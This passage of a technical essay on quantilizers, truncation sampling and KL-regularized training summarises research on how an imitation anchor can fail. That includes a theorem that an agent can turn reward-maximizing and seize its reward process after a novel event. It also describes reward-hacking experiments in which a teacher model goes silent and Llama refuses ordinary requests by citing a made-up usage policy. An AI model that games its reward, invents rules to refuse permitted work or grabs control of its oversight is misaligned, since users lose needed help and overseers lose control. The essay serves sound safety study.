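| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Searching for probable text produced loops, because each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious. Plain sampling avoided loops but often produced incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the "unreliable tail" of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together have too much probability. If the model has a 1% chance of drawing a bad token at each step, 87% of 200-token texts will contain at least one, and one bad token can lead to more.

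Their remedy, top-p or nucleus sampling, is a form of truncation. At each step it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%.

### Why truncation works, and what it wrongly removes

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain the tail as a by-product of training. If a model gives a token zero probability and the token then occurs, the loss is infinite, so the model hedges by giving every token a little probability. They treat the model as a mixture of the human distribution and a nearly uniform smoothing distribution Q:

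m(a) = λh(a) + (1 − λ)Q(a),

where λ is close to 1. Suppose Q never gives a token more than u, which is about 1/V for a vocabulary of V tokens. If people would never use a token, then h(a) = 0 and m(a) = (1 − λ)Q(a) ≤ (1 − λ)u. Discarding every token at or below this limit therefore removes all the spurious probability. It also removes any token that people do use, but so rarely that its probability under the model falls below the limit.

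Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has to complete the sentence "To save electricity, replace the old ...". Let λ be 0.95 and Q exactly uniform, so that smoothing adds 0.0005% to every word's probability. The last two columns show the results of discarding words with probabilities below 0.001% and of top-p sampling with p = 0.9.

| Next word | People | Imitator | Threshold of 0.001% | Top-p |
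|---|---|---|---|---|
| lights | 70% | 66.5% | 70% | 72.9% |
| fridge | 26% | 24.7% | 26% | 27.1% |
| windows | 4% | 3.8% | 4% | 0 |
| chandelier | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0 | 0 |
| 9,996 other words | 0 | 5.0% | 0 | 0 |

Without truncation, one draw in twenty is a word nobody would write. The threshold restores the human distribution almost exactly, losing only "chandelier". Top-p also discards "windows", because the two most likely words account for more than 90% of the probability. Hewitt and colleagues found the same fault in GPT-2 Large, which gives "Trump" a probability of 96% after "Donald", so top-p with p = 0.95 excludes every other continuation.

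A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness. Thousands of words can follow "The", each with a low probability, and the threshold discards most of them. Hewitt and colleagues therefore lower the threshold when the model's distribution is spread over many tokens. In 294 comparisons of long documents, human judges chose this method's text 53% of the time and top-p's 40%.

The smoothing model is an idealization. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove a guarantee that doesn't assume any particular form of error. Suppose the model gives every token at least e^(−δ) times its human probability. If people never use token a, the other tokens have a total human probability of 1, so the model gives them at least e^(−δ) in total and gives a at most 1 − e^(−δ). Keeping only tokens with a model probability above 1 − e^(−δ) therefore removes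 every token that people never use.

The condition is demanding. At the thresholds Hewitt and colleagues suggest, around 0.0009, the proof applies only if the model never underestimates any token's probability by more than about 0.09%. Training reduces the average loss but doesn't enforce such a limit. Finlayson and colleagues describe one reason to expect larger errors. A language model computes the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't represent every possible distribution.

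They also use this restriction to work out which tokens people must sometimes use. In a small example, their method rejects a token with a probability of 33% and keeps one with 17%, which no probability threshold could do. In tests with GPT-2, human judges only narrowly favored the resulting text.

### Do current models still have these faults?

The tail matters less than it did for GPT-2, at least for ordinary accuracy. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open-weight models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a higher temperature moves probability into the tail. On models whose accuracy held up as the temperature rose, no truncation method beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, although with 50 questions per test La Rosa could not rule out gains of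 up to 9 points. At 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on the multiple-choice questions, mostly because they ran on without reaching an answer. Truncation recovered nearly all of the loss in the models La Rosa tried it on. Such tests would not reveal an error that occurs once in a million outputs.

Language models still get stuck in loops. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports a repetition rate of 26.6% for a language model that always takes the most probable token, against 5.9% with sampling. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but severe looping returned with models that reason at length before answering. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes such models repeating the same argument in meaningful sentences, a kind of loop that filters for repeated phrases miss. *The Probabilistic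 Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers have largely stopped using beam search for conversation and creative writing. The exact searches described above cover models of up to 7 billion parameters, so they don't show how often the most probable output of a much larger model is empty.

About a dozen truncation methods are now in use. Min-p, for example, keeps tokens with at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability, and *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes cutting where the model's scores drop most steeply. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, point out that nearly all of these methods keep the most probable tokens down to some cutoff. Methods of this kind can't discard a bad token while keeping a good one to which the model assigns a lower probability. They also cite a re-examination of min-p in which its reported advantage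 disappeared once every method got the same amount of tuning.

### Would truncation repair the cost bound?

A designer could truncate the imitator at every token and then quantilize over whole plans. If the smoothing account is right, this helps a lot with a single token. When the threshold is twice the smoothing limit, as in the table, at least half of any remaining token's probability comes from the human part of the mixture, so m(a)/h(a) is at most 2λ. Rescaling divides this by the share of probability that truncation kept, which is 0.95 in the table, so the largest likelihood ratio falls from infinity to 2.

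The ratios multiply over a whole plan, so a text with 20 tokens near the threshold could be about a million times more likely under the truncated model than among people. Truncation would make even a perfect imitator inaccurate, because it makes the remaining tokens too likely. If it removed 5% of the probability at each of 200 steps, any text the model could still generate would become about 28,500 times too likely.

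Khanbayov and Kurban measured how quickly such differences accumulate. They ran min-p and top-p on the same small model, using shared random draws to keep the two outputs identical for as long as possible. On 200 mathematics problems, 73% of the pairs had diverged within 256 tokens and 93.5% within 1,024. In their wider comparisons, accuracy differed little between methods whose outputs diverged almost every time. Ordinary quality scores can therefore stay nearly the same despite large changes in the probabilities of whole texts, and the cost bound depends on those probabilities.

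A text can be implausible even when each of its tokens is plausible. Always taking the most probable token is the most severe truncation possible, and it left GPT-2 in a loop almost three times out of four. Even with top-p sampling, one of GPT-2's passages about stranded whales turned into a passage about birds. If every token had a nonzero human probability given everything before it, the whole text would also have a nonzero probability, but it could be far below one in a billion. A model that fails to account for something earlier in the text can also give a high probability to a token that contradicts it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is very difficult to know which whole sequences truncation excludes.

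Shaham and Levy (2021), in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, applied top-p truncation to an English–French translation model and then searched for the most probable translation that remained. BLEU was 40.6 with p = 0.6, about as good as ordinary beam search, but fell to 27.8 with p = 0.9. Strong truncation made the search safe for translation, where a narrow range of outputs is often enough, but a quantilizer that truncated so strongly would also lose many of the unusual human plans it is meant to find.

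A utility function can also favor errors outside the tail. The plan to tamper with the electricity meter consists of ordinary words. If the imitator gives "meter" a 1% probability at the decisive point, a threshold of 0.001% does not remove the word, and a small q can still make the plan certain.

The designer could instead discard whole plans to which the imitator assigns a low probability. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) offers some support, since very improbable answers to its test questions were usually wrong, although beyond a certain point a higher probability no longer suggested a correct answer. But any 1,000-token plan is extremely improbable, sensible or not. A cutoff would tend to favor short and repetitive plans, and it would keep a harmful plan if the imitator overestimated its probability enough.

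## A language model rewarded for a student's cheerfulness

Exact search of a translation model often returned an empty translation. Cohen and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a language model playing a teacher in a written conversation. They rewarded it according to how positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher learned to send empty messages, which the student answered with more empty messages. Training limited how far the teacher could move from an ordinary language model, and sending empty messages stayed within that limit.

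Such limits are the standard safeguard in KL-regularized reinforcement learning. They apply to KL(P‖m), the divergence of the trained policy P from the imitator m, added up over everything the agent does. KL(P‖m) is the average amount of evidence for P over m that an observer would gain from seeing the actions if P produced them. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. Even a small limit can allow actions that the imitator would almost never take. Such actions normally use up much of the limit, but the theory behind the experiment explains how they can come to use little of it.

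### What a careful imitator can't rule out

The theory concerns an ideal imitator that learns by Bayesian reasoning. It starts with a huge collection of weighted hypotheses about how people act. Each hypothesis is a program that gives probabilities for the next action. Whenever a person acts, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its own prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

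The starting weights come from Solomonoff induction, which gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The program length of a function, written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it in some fixed programming language. For an event, the program has to read a history and determine whether the event occurs in it. The event "this is step 1,000,000" has a short program, while the paper's example, "the next action will probably send an email to the White House", needs a much longer one.

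Now take an event E that has never happened, and any hypothesis about people. One can write a second program, a twin, that copies the hypothesis until E happens and from then on searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible utility. The twin is longer than the original by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d bits.

Here U is the utility function and c is a number that determines when the search can stop. c equals the target utility multiplied by the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and one can adjust the target to make c simple. The constant d covers the code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

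The twin's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change that ratio. Every hypothesis has such a twin, so when E happens for the first time, the twins together hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of all the weight. From that moment they all predict the same high-utility policy, π. For every sequence of actions a, then,

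m(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) × π(a).

The ratio π(a)/m(a) is never more than 2^Δ, so KL(π‖m) is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. This is Theorem 1 of the paper. An agent that maximizes utility subject to that KL bound will get at least as much utility as π.

Suppose the fire alarm has never sounded in the office with the electricity bill. The records fit the hypothesis that employees will behave sensibly after an alarm, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that, from the first alarm on, employees will do whatever cuts the bill most. If the second hypothesis takes 15 more bits to write down, it has 1/32,768 of the first one's weight, and more days without an alarm won't change that ratio. Once the alarm sounds, an agent can cut the bill by any means for the rest of its life, with a total divergence from the imitation of only about 10.4 nats.

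The total stays this low because the imitator treats the agent's past actions as evidence about how people act. After a few ruthless cuts, the second hypothesis has predicted better than the first, so further cuts are no longer surprising. The event also doesn't need to happen soon, because the agent uses none of its budget while it behaves exactly like the imitator.

The theorem holds even if the people in the records would never behave like π after an alarm. That π is dangerous is a separate assumption. In the case that most concerns Cohen and colleagues, utility is the total reward, so K(U) is tiny, and the only way to get nearly the maximum forever is to seize control of the process that issues the reward. They cite earlier theoretical work for this last claim, which the theorem doesn't prove.

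### Why more data barely helps

The amount of training data doesn't appear in Δ. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet happened. After the alarm has sounded several times and employees have behaved sensibly each time, the second hypothesis loses its weight, and the agent has to find a different event that takes longer to describe.

Proposition 2 in the paper concerns how quickly this happens. At any time, some event is the simplest one that has not yet happened but will. As time passes, the program length of that simplest event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the elapsed time and the logarithm of that logarithm.

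The proof uses only the step number. The event "this is step T" happens exactly once, and its program is about as long as the shortest description of the number T. Most large numbers have long descriptions, but a few have very short ones, so however long the records are, some later step has a short description. After a billion steps, for example, steps 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰ are still to come.

No real agent will reach step 10¹⁰⁰, so how much the result matters in practice depends on whether simple new events also occur within an agent's working life. Cohen and colleagues expect that they do, citing self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your past month with the simplest one from your second month of life. The recent one is surely more complicated, but most people could still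 describe it in a sentence.

### The teacher and the student

They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator, so they measured the teacher's KL divergence from what Mixtral would have written in the teacher's place. The agent was a small network that read Mixtral's internal activations and adjusted the probabilities of the teacher's next token. A sentiment classifier called DistilBERT rated each of the student's replies from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent's reward was the sum of these ratings over a 256-token conversation.

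Developers usually subtract a fixed penalty per unit of KL divergence from the reward. The penalty proved hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, it could ignore the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that also kept the agent from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore designed the network to have a fixed KL budget for each conversation, and they raised that budget gradually during the first half of training. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to get much less reward than the others.

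With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher said nothing. DistilBERT rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5, and empty exchanges are so short that many fit into one conversation. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but the agent still used almost all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

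Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came in the first few messages. After several empty messages, a language model assigns a high probability to another one, just as GPT-2 assigned a high probability to a repeated phrase repeating again. Once the agent had started the pattern, continuing it added almost no further divergence.

If so, a longer conversation should not dilute the effect. The agents then continued training on 512-token conversations with the same total KL budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The agents with a 10-nat budget sent empty messages about as often as before, and those with a 20-nat budget sent them more often. A small divergence per token can therefore still allow a conversation that is abnormal throughout. The paper recommends limiting the total divergence.

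GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose each side, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

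A larger budget made the teacher worse and simpler. The harm was mild (a silent teacher probably comes across as condescending), but the reward had seemed reasonable for ordinary conversations, where a cheerful student is usually a sign of a decent teacher.

The experiment left one premise of the theory untested. In the theorem, π has a short program because "search for whatever gets the most reward" is a short instruction, even if the resulting behavior is intricate. Silence is simple behavior that can be described without mentioning reward. So the experiment showed that a small budget is enough to push an imitator into a simple pattern, but not that the same budget is enough to produce general reward-seeking. All the conversations also started from the same transcript, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of novelty from a language model's ordinary tendency to continue a pattern.

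### How often would a real teacher stay silent?

The budget limits the agent's divergence from Mixtral, but Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent ended up farther from the human data. If an agent always behaves in a way that people do with probability h, its KL divergence from people is at least log(1/h). Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the divergence exceeds 10 nats for anything people do in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations. They find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training. The 10-nat agents would then be more than 10 nats from people, even though they are by design within 10 nats of Mixtral.

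The conclusion is likely, but the calculation supports it less strongly than it seems to, because it assumes an agent that is always silent, and the 10-nat agents only partly succeeded at staying silent. If an agent were silent in half of its conversations, the same calculation would give more than 10 nats only if people were silent in fewer than about one in two billion conversations. Nobody has counted how often people are silent. Mixtral also learned from documents, which can include transcripts with missing lines, so silence may be more common in its training data than in real teaching.

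### From a KL budget to a quantilizer's q

A quantilizer makes every action it keeps 1/q times as likely, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q), as long as the cutoff doesn't fall in the middle of an action. A KL budget of b nats therefore corresponds to q = e⁻ᵇ. If the quantilizer treats a whole transcript as one action, 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000, and 20 nats to about 1 in 485 million.

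Beirami and colleagues examine the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base model. It is accurate when n is small compared with the number of likely outputs and too high otherwise. By that formula, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. At 20 nats, a quantilizer that draws until it finds one transcript in the top fraction would need about 485 million draws on average. Reinforcement learning reached the same distance from Mixtral on two graphics processors in a few days. A quantilizer built by sampling thus has some accidental protection, because its designers can't practically draw enough samples to use a q small enough to reach the rarest mistakes.

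An agent can be silent in practically every conversation and stay within 20 nats of Mixtral only if Mixtral itself gives silent conversations a total probability of at least about one in 485 million. If those conversations rank highest, a quantilizer with q below that probability would choose only silent conversations.

Theorem 1 also applies to quantilizers, because its proof limits every ratio π(a)/m(a), not only their average. With q = 2^(−Δ), the limit becomes π(a) ≤ m(a)/q, and no agent within that limit gets more utility than a quantilizer. So after a new event, a quantilizer over whole plans with q at or below 2^(−Δ) gets at least as much utility as π. If only dangerous plans offer that much utility, it will choose them. Its cost bound relative to the imitator still holds, but the imitator's expected cost now includes the small chance that people turn into ruthless optimizers.

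A critic of quantilizers similarly argued in an online post that if the base distribution favors short programs, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer whose strategy has to fit into about n bits. Theorem 1 shows that an imitator of perfectly safe people can become such a base distribution whenever something new happens.

With a larger q, a quantilizer is much safer than an agent with the matching KL budget. Suppose the imitator gives the ruthless policy a probability of exactly 2^(−Δ), and this policy ranks above every other policy. The table shows how often each agent could follow it.

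| Δ, in bits | Imitator | Agent with 10 nats | Quantilizer, q = 1/22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 33,000 | 97% | 67% |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 51% | 1 in 49,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 15% | 1 in 6 × 10²⁵ |

The KL budget limits the average divergence from the imitator, so an agent can use the whole budget on a fraction of cases and behave like the imitator in the rest. Following a policy that has a probability of 1 in 10³⁰ under the imitator uses about 69 nats, so an agent with a budget of 10 nats can follow it roughly one time in seven. The quantilizer can multiply the policy's probability by at most about 22,000, which leaves it negligible.

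The theorem's threat to quantilizers therefore depends on Δ. Nobody has calculated Δ for a realistic agent, but a program that can plan well in the real world would surely take more than 15 extra bits, and probably more than 100, so the theorem alone doesn't threaten a quantilizer with q = 1/1000. But the theorem gives only a minimum for the imitator's probability of such behavior, and a model trained on real text could give it a much higher probability. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a route that needs no unprecedented event. The post warns that as q shrinks, a quantilizer selects text from less and less likely authors, one of which might be a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant human biologist.

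### Do the results apply to real language models?

Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis, which no real machine can do. A neural network might have nothing corresponding to the hypothesis that people become ruthless after the first fire alarm. The paper responds that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone trying to make imitators more careful and open-minded. The paper also relies on an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate the same preference for short programs.

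*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites newer research in support of that preference. It also gives a more precise account of novelty, using the stopping complexity of a moment, which is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts exactly then. If a short program can pick out a moment, a short program can also describe a world whose rules change at that moment, so a universal prior gives such worlds substantial weight. The paper applies this to predictions about an agent's environment, but the reasoning is the same as for the twins.

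Their mathematics also implies that highly novel moments are rare. When a random program is run on a history, the probabilities that it halts at each particular moment add up to less than 1. Fewer than 1,000 moments in any history, however long, can therefore have a probability above 0.001, although an agent waiting for such a moment needs only one.

None of this shows that real networks share the problem. A network could prefer simple explanations of the data without keeping a calibrated weight on every simple exception that the data hasn't tested. It might then be safer than the ideal imitator, or wrong in less predictable ways.

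Mixtral was also weak by current standards, and the agent trained on top of it was tiny. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both were too weak to show the failure the theorem describes. A better imitator would presumably assign a lower probability to silent teachers, but a better optimizer would find exploits that this agent missed.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested KL penalties on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model with 14 billion parameters supplied the reward, and a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, measured the quality that the reward was supposed to represent. Without a penalty, Llama's reward from the smaller judge kept rising while its scores from the larger one fell. Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all led to similar results. Unlike in the Mixtral experiment, Llama had already been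 tuned to follow instructions, and the penalty set no fixed budget.

In other runs, Liu and colleagues used judges that reason before they give a score, and Llama learned to refuse requests, cite a made-up usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising the refusal. When one user asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, Llama replied that platform policy didn't allow it to write text, and gpt-oss-120b gave the reply 9 out of 9. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same Llama model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show how well one works. But a stronger model, with much stronger judges, did arrive at a strategy almost as simple as silence.

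Other results are more favorable to the penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty became unnecessary only when the reward model was deliberately pessimistic. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why results differ. When the reward accepts some bad answers, a KL penalty holds the model to the mixture of accepted answers that the base model already produces. This helps only if that mixture is better than the one the model would reach without the penalty. In one experiment where it was worse, a strong penalty reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

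The paper's claim that all leading language models are KL-regularized to an imitator is now out of date. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omit the KL penalty entirely, so the penalty's weakness is less of a concern for those models than the lack of one.

### Does reward extrapolate farther than behavior?

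In an online discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that imitation is the weak point. The reader argued that reinforcement learning is also limited, because past rewards don't always indicate what will be rewarded in a new situation. Where they do, past behavior probably also indicates what normal behavior would be. Keeping an agent close to an imitator might then fail only in situations where past rewards are also uninformative.

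Another participant replied that reward extrapolates farther than imitation, because people can judge that an AI has won a game of chess, brought them safely to their destination or cured malaria, even if it took steps they would never have taken themselves. If so, the theorem's scenario is more plausible. In a new situation, the agent could still predict what earns reward when the imitator could no longer predict what people would do, so the pressure to optimize would remain after the restraint had failed.

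But the same reply is also an argument against restraining agents in this way at all. If abnormal steps can lead to good ends, an agent that has to act like a person will miss many of those ends. A third participant thought the plan would work only until someone wanted an AI to do what people can't. Cohen and colleagues largely concede this, since they expect their approach to allow moderately superhuman performance without catastrophe but offer no route to the best possible performance. Their proposed remedy, an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, would keep the agent at least as close to human behavior as a limit based on the real human distribution would.

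Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes to many pixels cause a classifier to misidentify an object. Each of the teacher's empty messages incurs only a small penalty when scored token by token, but a one-line summary of the conversation would strike anyone as odd. The commenter suggested penalizing abnormality in such summaries as well. A perfect model of people would make this unnecessary, because it would already give the whole conversation a very low probability. With a learned model, the summaries would need a separate imitator, whose errors could be exploited in the same way.

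## Games: search anchored to imitated human play

It is easier to measure how people behave in games than in settings such as teaching, where nobody knows how often a real teacher would answer a student with silence. Public servers store huge numbers of human games along with the players' ratings and the results, so researchers can measure both how human an agent's play is and how well it plays. Most of the agents below aren't quantilizers, but all of them rely on a learned model of human players.

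### Carey's quantilizers

The table gives the details of the three tasks on which Carey tested quantilizers.

| Task | Human recordings | Utility function | Real goal | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Hop forward without falling | Leaned and fell over |
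| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey recorded the car task alone and Hopper with a student volunteer, and took the pinball games from a public dataset.

Carey selected the best recordings first and trained the networks only on those, rather than selecting among an imitator's outputs. If an imitator's mistakes have a total probability s, selecting among its outputs can raise that to s/q. When the selection comes first, it acts on real human behavior, and the probability of the imitator's mistakes stays at s. But s is likely to be larger, because the network has less to learn from. The top 1% of the recordings amounts to about 38 runs of Hopper, nine of Mountain Car and four games of pinball.

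Carey tested q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, training each quantilizer five times. In Mountain Car and Hopper, a smaller q led to higher utility, as the theory predicts, but pinball showed no clear trend. On the real goal in Hopper, the quantilizers with q above 0.01 did little better than plain imitation. In pinball, the one task with a theoretical guarantee, quantilizers did worse than plain imitation. Imitation error might explain this, since pinball had the fewest recordings and the most complicated input (images of the screen). But this is a guess, because Carey reports no measure of how closely the networks matched the players.

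One clear error in Hopper came from averaging actions. The networks predicted how likely a player was to push each joint one way, the other way or not at all. The agent then applied the average of these actions instead of drawing one at random. If half the players would push forward and half would push back, the agent does nothing, which none of them would have chosen.

### Search with a human anchor

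In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined models of human players with search. For chess, they used Maia, a family of neural networks that predict the moves of players on the server Lichess. Each network learned from about 10 million games between players in a narrow band of ratings, such as 1900 to 1999. Ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games.

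Their search method, Monte Carlo tree search, explores possible continuations one at a time. In each position it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × m(a) × √N / (N(a) + 1).

Here Q(a) is the average estimated result of the continuations explored after move a, m(a) is the imitator's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries over all moves. The second term directs the search toward moves that people would probably play, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The agent then plays each move with probability proportional to N(a).

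A large constant c keeps the agent close to the imitator m, and a small c lets it play whatever looks best. According to an earlier result that Jacob and colleagues rely on, the final policy P approximately maximizes the expected result minus λ × KL(m‖P), where λ is about c/√N and N is the amount of search. For a fixed c, quadrupling the amount of search halves λ. The limit on the silent teacher applied to KL(P‖m), but here the order is reversed, so the penalty is mainly for neglecting moves the imitator makes and less for adding moves it rarely makes.

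The table shows the results with 50 continuations per move, using the Maia model for ratings of 1900 to 1999. Accuracy is how often the agent's most probable move matched the human's move. A draw counts as half a win.

| c | Chess: accuracy | Chess: wins against imitator | Go: accuracy | Go: wins against imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
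| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

With moderate search, the agent played much better than the imitator and also predicted people better. At c = 2, its average loss on human chess moves was 1.418 nats, compared with 1.440 for the imitator. So moving away from the imitator brought the agent closer to real players, which could happen only because the imitator differed from them systematically. Jacob and colleagues calculated the loss from a smoothed version of the policy, because the search sometimes never tried the move a person had played, which would have made the loss infinite.

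### Why imitators of strong players play worse than the players

The imitator does not plan the way strong players do. Jacob and colleagues report that the Maia chess model for ratings of 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. In Go, imitators trained on games by top experts and masters have reached only a middling expert level.

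Suppose two equally common positions look alike, but capturing a pawn wins in one and loses in the other. A strong player works this out and almost always captures only in the first. A network that can't distinguish the positions gives the capture a probability of 50% in both, which is right on average but means it makes the losing capture half the time in the second position. If the player would make that mistake once in 1,000 such positions, the likelihood ratio of network to player for that move is 500. Actions sampled from a quantilizer's base distribution can therefore do far more harm than people's own actions would, even if the distribution predicts most of those actions well.

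Search improved predictions more for higher-rated players and for slower games, which supports this explanation. For players rated 1900 to 1999, the gain was 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games that gave each player 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They move at the same time, and nobody is likely to win without help from rivals. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. An agent that has only played against copies of itself may have learned signals that people don't use.

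For this game, Jacob and colleagues developed a method called piKL-hedge. It samples up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from the imitator, then simulates the turn over many rounds. In each round, it gives a set of orders a the probability

P(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + λ log m(a)) / (κ + λ)],

where Q(a) is the average score that a would have earned against the other players' choices so far, and κ shrinks toward zero as the rounds continue. Once κ is negligible, P(a) is proportional to m(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). This policy maximizes the expected score minus λ × KL(P‖m), the same kind of penalty that developers use in reward training for language models.

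Suppose one set of orders has an expected score one percentage point higher than another. The agent multiplies the imitator's odds in favor of the better orders by about 1.1 when λ = 0.1, and by about 22,000 when λ = 0.001.

Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the ratio P(a)/m(a) can't exceed e^(1/λ), so this policy also has a cost bound. For λ = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/22,000. For λ = 0.001, it is about 10⁴³⁴, which is too large to matter in practice. Without an upper limit on the score, the ratio would have no fixed limit either.

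With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, its score was about 5% higher than that of unanchored search, and its accuracy about 6% higher. In games among a mixed pool of agents, its average score was 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best unanchored search and 7.9% for the imitator.

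Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues extended the method to train an agent called Diplodocus in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). They replaced the single λ with a range of values, so that the agent plans for some opponents who play much like the imitator and others who mostly pursue a high score. They held a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The table gives each agent's rank among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Seven equally skilled players would each average a score of 14.3%.

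| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger anchor | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker anchor | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to beat the imitator | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. DORA's result is clearer. It scored no better than average in games with six human players, although the same method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy.

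BRBot exploits a fidelity gap. It trained against copies of the imitator, which makes very bad moves more often than people do, so BRBot could learn strategies that work only if opponents make those mistakes. In a separate test against a varied population of other agents, it scored 18%, and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

After the first turn, however, Diplodocus chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001, which hardly restrained it. The human model was useful mainly for predicting the other players and for estimating how games among people would continue. The anchor did have an effect in training, where Diplodocus-High used λ values of 0.01 and 0.1. Its network remained good at predicting human orders, while the networks of agents trained without an anchor drifted from human play. But the tournament is better evidence that a model of people helps an agent win than that an anchor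 makes the agent's own behavior safe.

### Playing better than everyone in the data

Selection can change behavior even without a utility function. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models on Lichess games, each using only players rated up to a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the text of the games, with no information about which moves were good. At a temperature of 0.001, which practically means always taking the most probable move, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of about 1500. The 1500 model played no better than the best players in its data.

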